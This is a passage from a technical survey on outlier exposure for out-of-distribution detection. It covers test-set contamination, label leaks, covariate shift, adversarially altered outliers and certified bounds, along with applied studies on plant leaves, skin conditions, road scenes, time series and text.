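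If the objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard are spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about a third of that test set shows something from the 800 auxiliary classes in the experiment with 200 ImageNet classes. The auxiliary and test categories, which were meant to be separate, would then overlap. That overlap should have helped OE, which would make its gain of 1.5 points look even weaker.

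The same contamination can also harm training. Five of the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected came from ImageNet-21K, and between 20% and 53% of their images contained an ImageNet-1K object. Creating an auxiliary outlier set by removing the 1,000 class names from ImageNet-21K is likely to leave a similar share of contaminated images. OE would then train the classifier to be unsure about some of the objects it should recognise.

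### A leak that lowers the score

Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers makes a detector look better than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a mistake with the opposite effect. A detector tested on scanned documents, with memos as the near-OOD class, got an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, because memos were in both the classifier's training data and the detector's sample of normal documents. The detector correctly rated memos as normal, but the test counted each one as a miss. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the models, the AUROC was 91.1%.

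The error is easy to make because a class that resembles the others seems an ideal near-OOD test. Balachandran proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the classifier. It flags a test set if a simple classifier given the labels can separate the supposed outliers almost perfectly, but the best detector without labels has an AUROC below 65%. A truly difficult class that is new to the model would usually be hard to separate even with labels.

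The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The cases came from only four trained networks, so they are not independent, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Balachandran also applied the check to 24 standard pairs of ID data and outliers. It flagged one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the pair's difficulty rather than a leak. The widely used benchmarks therefore seem free of this fault, and the warning applies mainly to people who build their own near-OOD tests by holding out classes.

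### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

The tests so far compare outliers with clean ID images and leave out covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues call a test full-spectrum if it also includes altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, and counts them as ID data. For ImageNet, they added corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

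With these additions, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.2% to 72.3%. Detectors evidently respond to an image's appearance as well as its content.

Some of the extra rejections are not mistakes from an operator's point of view, because the classifier would have mislabelled many of the flagged images. Its accuracy was 76.2% on the clean images and 54.4% once the altered ones were included. Training on distorted ID images reduced the problem somewhat. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted copies, raised accuracy by three points and raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, another post-hoc detector, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

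OE could plausibly make things worse, since it trains a network to be unsure about images that differ from the ID data. Li and colleagues tested this by training two sets of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one in the ordinary way and one with TIN-597 as auxiliary outliers. They weighted the outlier loss at 0.5, used batches of 128 ID images and 256 outliers, and averaged the results over three runs.

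The detection results come from the six test sets in OpenOOD. OE improved detection on most of them but not on MNIST, whose greyscale handwritten digits look nothing like the photographs in TIN-597. The far-OOD average hides this kind of failure because OE's gain of 5.27 points is averaged over MNIST and three other test sets. If MNIST contributed nothing, the other three gained an average of about seven points.

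For classification under covariate shift, they used three sets of images that have the same labels as CIFAR-10 but a different appearance:

- STL-10, a separate collection of photographs, restricted to the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes
- CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy compression

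Li and colleagues report that OE reduced accuracy by over 10% on these datasets and also caused a significant loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 loss is harder to reconcile with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which OE lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.6% with the same network design and auxiliary outliers.

The uniform target alone does not explain the loss of accuracy under covariate shift. OE's optimal output mixes a uniform distribution into an ordinary classifier's prediction, which leaves the top label unchanged. An ideal OE classifier would therefore be less confident about a blurred dog but would still label it a dog. Real networks fall short of this ideal because, when training has pushed the logits for a certain kind of image close together, small errors are enough to put the wrong label first.

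The choice of auxiliary outliers may have contributed too. CINIC-10 includes shrunken ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the photographs in STL-10 also come from ImageNet. A network that learned from TIN-597 to give low-confidence predictions for anything resembling an ImageNet photograph would do badly on both, and would detect Tiny ImageNet well for the same reason. This would not explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, which has no connection with ImageNet. Repeating the experiment with outliers from the same source as CIFAR-10 would separate the damage due to the method from the damage due to this set of outliers.

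Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between detecting shifted inputs and handling them well, as part of a broader argument that such detectors answer the wrong question. Bai and colleagues had already tried to do both in 2023 with a method called SCONE. It extends WOODS. Bai and colleagues treat the unlabelled data from deployment as a mixture of three parts:

mixture = (1 − π_c − π_s) × ordinary ID data + π_c × altered ID data + π_s × outliers

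WOODS trains its detector to flag altered ID images as well as outliers. If the mixture is 50% altered images and 10% outliers, flagging all the altered images contributes five times as much to the objective as flagging all the outliers.

WOODS requires nearly all labelled ID images to fall on the correct side of the detector's boundary. SCONE also requires their energy scores to be below that boundary by a set margin, and is the same as WOODS when the margin is zero. A blurred photo of a dog shares many features with a clear one, so a network that moves clear photos far from the boundary will tend to keep blurred ones on the ID side.

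In Bai and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, SCONE classified corrupted images much more accurately than WOODS or OE, but in some tests it missed more outliers than WOODS. The unlabelled mixture already contained images with the corruption used in the test, an advantage that an operator may lack. The results therefore show that the conflict can be reduced when the alterations are already present in the incoming data, which is easier than handling alterations nobody has seen.

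### Outliers altered on purpose

An attacker can also alter an outlier to make the classifier confident about it. The usual attack computes how each pixel value affects the highest class probability, then moves every value slightly in the direction that raises it. Each change can be too small for a person to notice, but together the many changes can make the classifier confident.

Suppose a classifier gives an outlier equal logits for cat, dog and truck. Suppose also that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the truck logit changes by 0.05 per unit change in a typical value. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values. If the effects add up, moving each value by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction that raises the truck logit increases it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8. This raises the probability of "truck" from 33% to 98%.

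Ordinary OE offers little protection against altered inputs. Its loss penalises high confidence on each auxiliary outlier but not on the altered versions around it, so a detector with excellent results on unaltered outliers can fail on almost all of them after an attacker alters them. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Inkawhich and colleagues that found existing detectors easy to compromise, and add that a detector gives attackers another component to attack.

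ATOM, the variant of NTOM that also trains on altered images, runs such an attack on the outliers it selects and trains the network to reject the results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it resisted these attacks far better than methods that train only on unaltered outliers. Training requires more computing time because each attack takes several extra passes through the network for every batch. ATOM also doesn't guarantee protection, so a network that withstands the attacks its developers tried may still fail against a stronger or different one.

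Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed a method in 2020 that does provide a guarantee. It uses interval bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If every pixel value may change by up to ε, each value becomes an interval, and simple arithmetic gives an interval for every unit in the next layer. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b from inputs that can each vary by 0.1 can itself vary by at most 0.3. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower limit l_k and an upper limit u_k for each logit. No permitted change to the image can then raise the probability of label k above

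exp(u_k) / [exp(u_k) + sum of exp(l_j) over the other labels j]

If each of the three logits must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, no attack within the limit can produce a confidence above 58%. If they can range from −2 to 2, the bound is 96%, which is too high to be useful. The intervals tend to widen with every layer, so the bounds for an ordinary network are usually too high as well. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein therefore trained their networks to have low bounds on auxiliary outliers, and obtained useful bounds on types of outlier absent from training.

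The guarantee covers only small changes, and the method works with simpler networks than those that classify images best. It also cannot enforce a low confidence bound on every outlier, because some are so close to ID images that the permitted changes would turn one into the other. Training for such a bound on those outliers would lower the classifier's confidence on ID data too. The method therefore applies the strict loss only to the easier outliers in each batch and uses the ordinary OE loss for the rest.

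*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* avoids most of the loss of accuracy by using two networks. A small binary network estimates the ID share r, with a certified upper limit, and an ordinary classifier supplies the label probabilities. The method combines them with the formula for OE's best output, so the combined confidence can't exceed r + (1 − r)/K, however confident the classifier is. With K = 10 labels and a certified limit of 0.2 on r, the combined confidence is at most 28%. The formula never changes which label ranks first, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

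The guarantee applies to small changes around a particular outlier, and it is useful only if the binary network already gives that outlier a low ID share. An outlier that resembles neither the auxiliary data nor the ID data may get a high ID share even when unaltered, and the limit on its confidence will then also be high.

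## Studies in applied fields and on other kinds of data

Missing an outlier in an applied field can do more harm than mislabelling a house number as a cat or a lorry. For example, a patient with a rare disease might be diagnosed with eczema, or a car might fail to brake for a sofa in the road. Developers in these fields also need to know whether a general collection of photographs or text can serve as auxiliary outliers, or whether they have to collect outliers from the field itself.

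### Apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested outlier exposure on plant disease photographs, with auxiliary outliers from a general image collection. The ID data were photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one healthy and four diseased, with about 8,500 images for training. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet-1K classes. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD set. The table gives the AUROC.

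| Method | Trains on outliers? | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Independent outputs | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| OE | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy training | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra outlier class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The method with independent outputs replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so an unfamiliar image can get a low probability for all five classes. On flowers, this method did almost as well as OE by AUROC and better by FPR95 (74.5% against OE's 84.7%), though Shah does not specify which group the 95% refers to.

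Shah treats the extra outlier class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers. But OE trained on the same 1,600 images and also treated them all as outliers, so the comparison is fairer than that description suggests. However, the network with the extra class started from general ImageNet weights, whereas OE fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. A network already specialised in leaves may have lost features that would help it recognise cars and flowers, so the extra class may not account for all of the advantage over OE.

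The small dataset also made training difficult. Training from scratch with OE did not converge stably, although it had given the best results on CIFAR-10 in 2018. With a high learning rate and a large λ, the classifier's predictions on the leaves themselves became nearly uniform.

Shah's exact figures need some caution. Shah reports no variation between runs, and gives the AUROC of MSP on flowers as 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the text. The two values add up to about 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score.

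The near-perfect results show that 1,600 general photographs can be enough to teach a network to separate apple leaves from very different things. However, the network may have seen some cars in training, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they inspected, and ImageNet-1K has several classes of car. The test sets also lack the outliers that would worry a grower most, such as pear leaves or apple leaves with a sixth disease, although Shah mentions other crops among the inputs that such a classifier would receive.

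### Rare skin conditions

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) did test outliers of that kind in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*. They trained a classifier on the 26 most common skin conditions in a collection of 14,427 cases from California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs. The other 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, and some had only one.

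They divided the rare conditions into three groups that shared no conditions. They used the first group (68 conditions, 1,111 cases) as auxiliary outliers, the second to choose settings, and the third (65 conditions, 937 cases) as test outliers. All three groups came from the same collection as the ID data, so a network had little opportunity to recognise outliers by their source, as networks may have done on some image benchmarks.

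| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 72.1 | 69.1% |
| OE, scored by MSP | 72.9 | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all outliers | 75.6 | 72.8% |
| One extra class per rare condition | 78.3 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 71.3 | 50.5% |

OE gained less than a point, even though its auxiliary outliers came from the same field as the test outliers, possibly because many common conditions are hard to tell apart, as the accuracy of about 69% suggests. The model may then give low confidence to both common and rare conditions, as happened with the coins and poker chips. A reject class avoids this problem.

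The hierarchical loss, which Guha Roy and colleagues propose, extends the reject class. The network has 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 common conditions and the 68 rare ones in training, and the outlier score is the sum of the 68 rare-condition probabilities. The loss for each case is

−log p(correct condition) + λ × [−log p(correct group)]

where the group is either "common" or "rare". Suppose the network gives a training case of a rare condition 30% for the correct condition, 40% for the other rare conditions together and 30% for the common ones. The first term is 1.20 and the second is 0.36. The second term falls when probability moves from the common conditions to any rare one. Guha Roy and colleagues argue that this helps with conditions absent from training, which match none of the 68 but can still get a high total.

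The evidence for the second term is weak. At the best weight it added 1.1 points of AUROC, about one standard deviation over five training runs, and at higher weights it made performance much worse. Most of the improvement came from giving each rare condition its own class, which requires labels that a general set of outliers would not have.

Even the best single network ranked a common condition as more unusual than a rare one in about a fifth of pairs. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test set, compared with about 20% of cases in the original data, so a clinic would see more false alarms for each rare condition caught. However, the test excluded the 68 conditions used in training, which a clinic would continue to see, and Guha Roy and colleagues note that the results may therefore underestimate real performance.

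### Unexpected objects on the road

A driving system has to find outliers within an image, because a sofa on an otherwise ordinary street may take up only a small part of the image. Its segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "pedestrian", and outlier exposure can be applied to each pixel separately.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021) trained networks on the Cityscapes street scenes and added everyday photographs from the COCO collection as outliers. Their loss pushed the class probabilities towards uniform at the outlier pixels, and they tested the networks on separate road datasets with unexpected objects. They reported 52% fewer detection errors than the best baseline, although this figure includes the effect of a second step that filters out false alarms.

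PEBAL (Tian and colleagues, 2022) cuts objects out of COCO photographs and pastes them into street scenes. It adds an abstention class and adjusts the penalty for abstaining at each pixel according to that pixel's energy. Pasting gives the network examples of small outliers in ordinary surroundings, which whole photographs don't provide. But a pasted object may have sharp edges or the wrong lighting, and a network could learn to detect those flaws instead of the object itself.

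Both methods use COCO, a general collection of objects whose overlap with the test outliers needs checking. COCO contains animals and suitcases, and road tests often feature animals and lost cargo. Good results on those objects would not show how a detector responds to an object unlike anything in COCO.

### Time series: training on one type and testing on another

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on a different type of outlier from the one used in training. They used 158 public datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace or the movements of a wrist. The datasets came from two archives, UCR for single-channel series and UEA for series with several channels. Each dataset served in turn as the ID data, and the others counted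 as near-OOD if they had the same type of signal and far-OOD if they did not. Detectors were trained only on far outliers when they were to be tested on near ones, and vice versa.

Their own method, HyperTF, analyses each series over time and by frequency, and maps it to a point on a sphere. The outlier score is a distance from the ID classes. HyperTF trains on the auxiliary outliers through an extra loss that pulls two altered copies of the same outlier together and pushes them away from other outliers and from ID data. The table gives the percentage of test outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. The last column adds MixOE, which blends ID data with outliers.

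| Archive | Auxiliary outliers | Test outliers | Trained without outliers | Trained with outliers | With MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | Far | Near | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| UCR | Near | Far | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| UEA | Far | Near | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| UEA | Near | Far | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Training on far outliers improved detection of near ones in both archives, but only slightly in UCR. Training on near outliers slightly improved detection of far ones in UCR but worsened it on average in UEA. Detection in UEA improved a little for each of the five largest groups of far outliers, while the share of far outliers accepted from the remaining types rose from 1.32% to 5.55%.

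Lunardi and colleagues point out that the near-OOD reserve was much smaller and less diverse, so the two directions differ in the amount of auxiliary data as well as its type. The recovery with MixOE, which makes the reserve more varied, supports their view that limited coverage was the problem. The results therefore do not show that far outliers are generally better training data than near ones. The classification F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, also fell, from 82.5% to 79.1% in UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% in UEA.

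Ordinary OE did far worse. With MSP as the score, it accepted 72.6% of near outliers in UCR and 76.1% in UEA, while an ordinary classifier trained without outliers accepted 67.0% and 62.5%. The choice of score seems to explain much of this. When Lunardi and colleagues scored their outlier-trained HyperTF networks by MSP instead of distance, the share of near outliers accepted in UEA rose from 4.9% to 84.6%. The networks had learned features that separated the outliers, but their confidence did not reflect this.

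The protocol requires all series to have the same shape as the ID data, so outliers with too few channels get copies of their existing ones. A detector could recognise outliers of either type by their identical channels, which would let it transfer from one type to the other without learning anything about the signals.

The near-OOD group also seems to contain datasets that are barely distinct from the ID data. FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, for example, have the same series length, number of classes and test size and, judging by their names, differ mainly in the amount of training data. If one serves as an auxiliary outlier for the other, the network learns to reject examples of what it should recognise. This could explain part of the loss in classification.

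### Web text as a reserve for language models

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested outlier detection on models that write text, which have no short list of class labels. The outliers are texts of an unfamiliar kind. Most of them have a correct summary or translation, but an operator may still want to reject them because the model may not produce it. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to summarise BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

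A language model represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors averaged these vectors, which can hide an anomaly. For example, if every ID text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every outlier has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to emphasise and measures how far the resulting summary is from that of the ID texts. Training with auxiliary outliers applies the hypersphere classifier's loss to this distance and leaves the language model unchanged.

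For summarisation, the ID data were BBC articles and the auxiliary outliers were 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. For English-to-French translation, the auxiliary outliers were 100,000 texts from ParaCrawl, another web collection. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. The outlier scores are based on the model's representation of the input.

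| Task | Test outliers | Trained without outliers | Trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.9 | 0.05 |
| Summarisation | Articles from 38 news publications | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarisation | Casual dialogues | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation | Koran | 91.1 | 11.6 |
| Translation | Film and television subtitles | 66.4 | 29.3 |
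| Translation | News articles, 2014 | 95.1 | 63.2 |
| Translation | Information technology | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Translation | Medical text | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Translation | Legal text | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The average for translation, which includes two sets of news discussions, fell from 75.3% to 49.4%, but medical and legal text became harder to detect at this threshold. AP-OOD accepted 95.9% of legal texts, which is no better than flagging 5% of all inputs at random. Three other detectors trained on the same auxiliary data also accepted about 96% or 97% of them, so the problem probably comes from the data rather than AP-OOD. Standard training data for this translation task include documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations. Legal text may therefore resemble the ID data more than ordinary web pages do, in which case training against web pages would make it look even more normal.

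The number of auxiliary examples mattered less for easy outliers than for hard ones. With only eight auxiliary web texts, AP-OOD and two other detectors, one of them a plain binary classifier, were almost perfect on Reddit posts and dialogues. AP-OOD had detected all of these outliers even without auxiliary training data. On the two sets of news articles, AP-OOD's AUROC kept improving as Hofmann and colleagues added examples, up to 10,000.

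Hofmann and colleagues chose the settings for the detectors trained without outliers by measuring how well those detectors separated ID texts from held-out auxiliary texts. The figures for these detectors therefore still depend partly on outliers. A developer with no outliers would have to choose the settings some other way and might get worse results.

### When a general reserve was enough

General collections of auxiliary outliers worked best when the ID data were narrow and the test outliers came from an obviously different source. With a suitable loss, training on photographs of miscellaneous objects was enough to separate apple leaves from cars and flowers, and training on web pages was enough to separate BBC articles from news from other publications. Translation was harder, perhaps because its ID data covered more kinds of text. In that setting, the same auxiliary set improved detection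 of religious text and subtitles but worsened detection of legal text.

Detecting rare skin conditions probably calls for training on outliers from dermatology, since training on ImageNet photographs did little to help detect subtle defects in manufactured parts. But the dermatology study did not test general outliers, so it does not show how much worse they would have done. None of these studies compared general and specialised outliers on the same task.

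Outliers from the field were not enough by themselves, since ordinary OE gained only 0.8 points in dermatology. In all three studies that compared them, other ways of using auxiliary outliers beat OE with MSP by a wide margin on at least some tests. In the CIFAR comparisons by Bitterwolf and colleagues, by contrast, the choice of loss made little difference. Developers who get poor results from OE therefore have reason to try another loss or score before collecting more outliers.

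Researchers also chose all the test outliers in these studies in advance. The dermatology test is the closest to practice because its rare conditions came from real cases, but dermatologists had already diagnosed every case, so it contains no disease that was new to them. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for text.

A trial in routine use would provide more direct evidence. A clinic could run a detector on all incoming cases and have specialists examine everything it flagged and a random sample of what it accepted. The sample is essential because any outliers the detector missed would be among the accepted cases. It might have to be large, since if one accepted case in 1,000 were an outlier, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three. The results would apply only to that clinic and period, but they would include kinds of outlier that nobody had thought to put in a test set.

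## The argument over whether sampled outliers can represent the unknown

Every experiment on outlier exposure (OE) uses outliers that someone selected, and supporters and critics of the method disagree mainly about what the results imply for unselected inputs.

Researchers often distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a kind of input that the classifier has no label for but that its developers anticipated, such as foxes for the cat-or-dog classifier. An unknown unknown is a kind they did not anticipate. Auxiliary outliers are known unknowns, so OE can help with unknown unknowns only if what the network learns from auxiliary outliers carries over to kinds of input its developers did not anticipate.

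### General cues and nearby outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue from the premises that a network can learn cues that an input is unlike its ID data without modelling all of those data, and that cues learned from a large, varied collection of outliers also work on other kinds of outlier. If both premises are true, the auxiliary outliers do not need to resemble the ones that arrive later.

The second premise is empirical and holds only some of the time. Training on web photographs taught a digit classifier to reject emojis but hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 images. Giving difficult outliers more weight also made noise detection slightly worse, which is evidence against a single general cue for unfamiliarity. The network seems to learn several cues, and training reinforces only those that work on some of the auxiliary outliers.

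Lee and colleagues made a related claim for their GAN, that outliers close to the ID data are enough because they determine the boundary. Any path from familiar to unfamiliar inputs has to cross that boundary, but a classifier with low confidence there can become confident again further out, as Vernekar and colleagues showed with points on a plane. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built an extreme case for a classifier trained without outliers. Their outliers lay so far from the line between two ID classes that a linear classifier was more confident about every outlier than about any ID point, so MSP had an AUROC of 0%.

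Surrounding the ID data can also be much harder in many dimensions than it looks in a picture of points on a plane. Three outliers spaced evenly around a circle leave no direction more than 60 degrees from the nearest one. In 512 dimensions, the length of a ResNet-18's feature vector, the same coverage would take more than 10³² outliers. Real features probably vary in far fewer directions, so this is not an estimate of how many outliers OE needs. Mukhoti and colleagues' generated near-OOD images improved detection of house numbers, which gives the claim some experimental support, but geometry alone does not guarantee that result.

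### Whether a classifier measures the right thing

Li and colleagues think the trouble starts with the classifier. Their argument has three steps:

1. A classifier trained only on ID labels learns features that distinguish those labels from one another.
2. A detector based on its features measures how far an input lies from the training data in those features. A detector based on its logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose.
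3. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution, so some errors will remain however well the detector works.

Li and colleagues support the third step with errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are understandably unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as ID data, logit-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 60%. The outliers in that test came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose subjects do not overlap with the 1,000 classes. In the other direction, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers across 14 pretrained networks and three outlier sets, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

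This argument is strong against detectors that have no access to outliers, but it applies less directly to OE. Li and colleagues object that a classifier trained with OE is still misspecified because it can only choose among the ID classes. However, its probabilities can show that an input is an outlier. Ideally, a classifier with 1,000 labels would assign 50% each to "desk" and "lamp" for a photograph that shows both equally, and 0.1% to every label for an outlier of a kind well covered by the auxiliary set. MSP separates these two cases easily. The objection holds for ID inputs that are ambiguous among all the labels, such as the common side of a euro coin when the labels are issuing countries.

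An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues also suggests that the lack of a "none of these" output is not the main obstacle. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a separate probability for each label, so it could give all ten low values. Without outlier exposure, its average AUROC was 88.8%, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 89.3%. With outlier exposure, the figures rose to 97.1% and 97.8%.

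Li and colleagues' account of the right question shows why some information about outliers is necessary. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and ID data say nothing about the top half. Their example has ID data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the ID data flags points far from 0 on either side. The best detector for these outliers simply flags the points furthest to the right. The table compares the two, and adds what would happen if the outliers appeared on the other side.

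| Outlier score | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Position to the right | 92.1% | 7.9% |

Knowing where the outliers lie adds nearly seven points, but being wrong about where they lie makes the detector far worse than guessing. The argument is therefore as much a reason to want a sample of outliers as to distrust one. The title of *Position*, the version that Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, refers only to supervised classifiers, and the evidence supports this narrower claim better.

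### Features that suit one set of outliers

Li and colleagues also make an argument about features that bears more directly on OE. They used Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary, and asked whether the detector would improve if it ignored unhelpful directions in the feature space. They pooled the features of ID images and outliers and kept the directions in which the pool varied most.

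This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average across four networks. But the best directions depended on the outliers. For one vision transformer, 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD made that set easier to detect but made textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably harder to detect.

Li and colleagues refer back to this result when they criticise OE, but the experiment differs from OE in two ways. The networks were trained on ID labels alone and then kept fixed, whereas OE changes the features. A single outlier set also determined the directions each time, whereas OE is meant to use a varied collection. The result shows that tailoring a detector to one kind of outlier can worsen its detection of others, as Ye and colleagues found with labelled anomalies, but not that features learned from varied outliers fail to transfer. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested transfer more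 directly with their shared network, and the learned features helped with unseen outliers for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

Balachandran describes his own results as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 settings without leaks, a linear classifier trained with labelled outliers separated them from ID data with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the AUROC was 88% with labels and between 51% and 60% without. The data therefore contained the information needed to separate the outliers, but finding it required outliers. Because the labelled outliers came from the class being tested, the difference shows how much it helps to know the right outliers, not how much OE would gain from other ones.

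Researchers who build detectors have drawn different practical conclusions. *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues that OE's effectiveness depends on how representative the auxiliary data are, and therefore prefers post-hoc methods, but it does not test this claim. Hofmann and colleagues accept web text as a stand-in for unseen outliers, and their uneven translation results show both the benefit and the risk of doing so.

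### Cups, skyscrapers and hamsters

Li and colleagues consider an extra class for outliers the most natural remedy, but they think it works only when the training outliers closely resemble those the model encounters later. To show this, they trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining classes. The model assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

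This result is expected with such a small sample. Neither cups nor skyscrapers have fur, so the network could separate the porcupines from every training outlier by fur alone. It did not have to learn during training how a porcupine differs from a hamster.

The experiment is good evidence against using a narrow auxiliary set, but it provides little evidence about a broad one. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that OE needs varied outliers, and its supporters never claimed that two classes would be enough. The experiment also used an extra class instead of the uniform target, although the uniform target would probably have had the same problem with training outliers this narrow.

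The general conclusion is also too strong. Extra classes helped Shah's apple-leaf classifier reject flowers, and helped Guha Roy and colleagues' classifier reject rare skin conditions absent from training. Neither task is as hard as telling a hamster from a porcupine without having trained on any small animals, but both results show some transfer to outliers that don't closely resemble those used in training.

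Li and colleagues' own tests of pretrained networks suggest that coverage matters a great deal. Networks that had trained on ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K were much better than the others at detecting ImageNet-OOD, which comes from ImageNet-21K, but their ID accuracy was almost the same. Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images similar to the outliers reduces the problem. The same reasoning would favour a broad auxiliary set, provided it could include images similar to the outliers that matter. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many cases, such as autonomous driving, where the outliers differ each time.

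### Detecting what is missing

The auxiliary set might not need such images if one hypothesis about how detectors work is correct. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich, a co-inventor of OE, and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on logits succeed mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Training on outliers could then improve a detector by making its features for ID classes more specific. An emoji and a lorry both lack the features of a digit, so a network trained to reject one might also reject the other.

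Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis on photographs of single objects. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object. To find the features that responded to the object and not to its background, they then blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. Next, they examined 857 photographs of seven unfamiliar kinds of object, using the highest logit as the score. The weakness of features that normally respond to familiar objects explained virtually all the variation in the scores. In the photograph that the detector scored as most novel, this weakness accounted for 6.2 of the 7.5 logit points they traced to object-related features.

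The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%, as predicted.

Another of their experiments resembles OE. They divided CIFAR-100 at random into ten known classes, ten novel ones for testing and 80 auxiliary ones. A network trained on the known classes alone had an AUROC of 75.7%. Training it on the labelled auxiliary classes too, while scoring inputs only by the highest logit among the ten known classes as before, raised the AUROC to 88.6%. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, which fits the hypothesis.

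However, this experiment does not show that auxiliary classes help with novel types unlike them. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, such as small mammals, which include hamsters and mice. When the classes are divided at random, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that a given novel class has no other member of its group among the 80 auxiliary classes, so the network had almost always trained on something similar.

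It is also unclear whether the hypothesis describes networks trained with OE. Such a network can lower its confidence because familiar features are missing, but it could also learn features of the auxiliary outliers and lower its confidence when those are present. Relying on missing familiar features should transfer to a wide range of outliers, while relying on learned outlier features would work only on outliers that share them. Blurring experiments on these networks could help distinguish the two cues.

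If the hypothesis is correct, the detector will miss some outliers. A photograph of a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one still contains all the familiar features, so the detector will accept it. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that classifiers confidently mistake for known ones because they are so similar.

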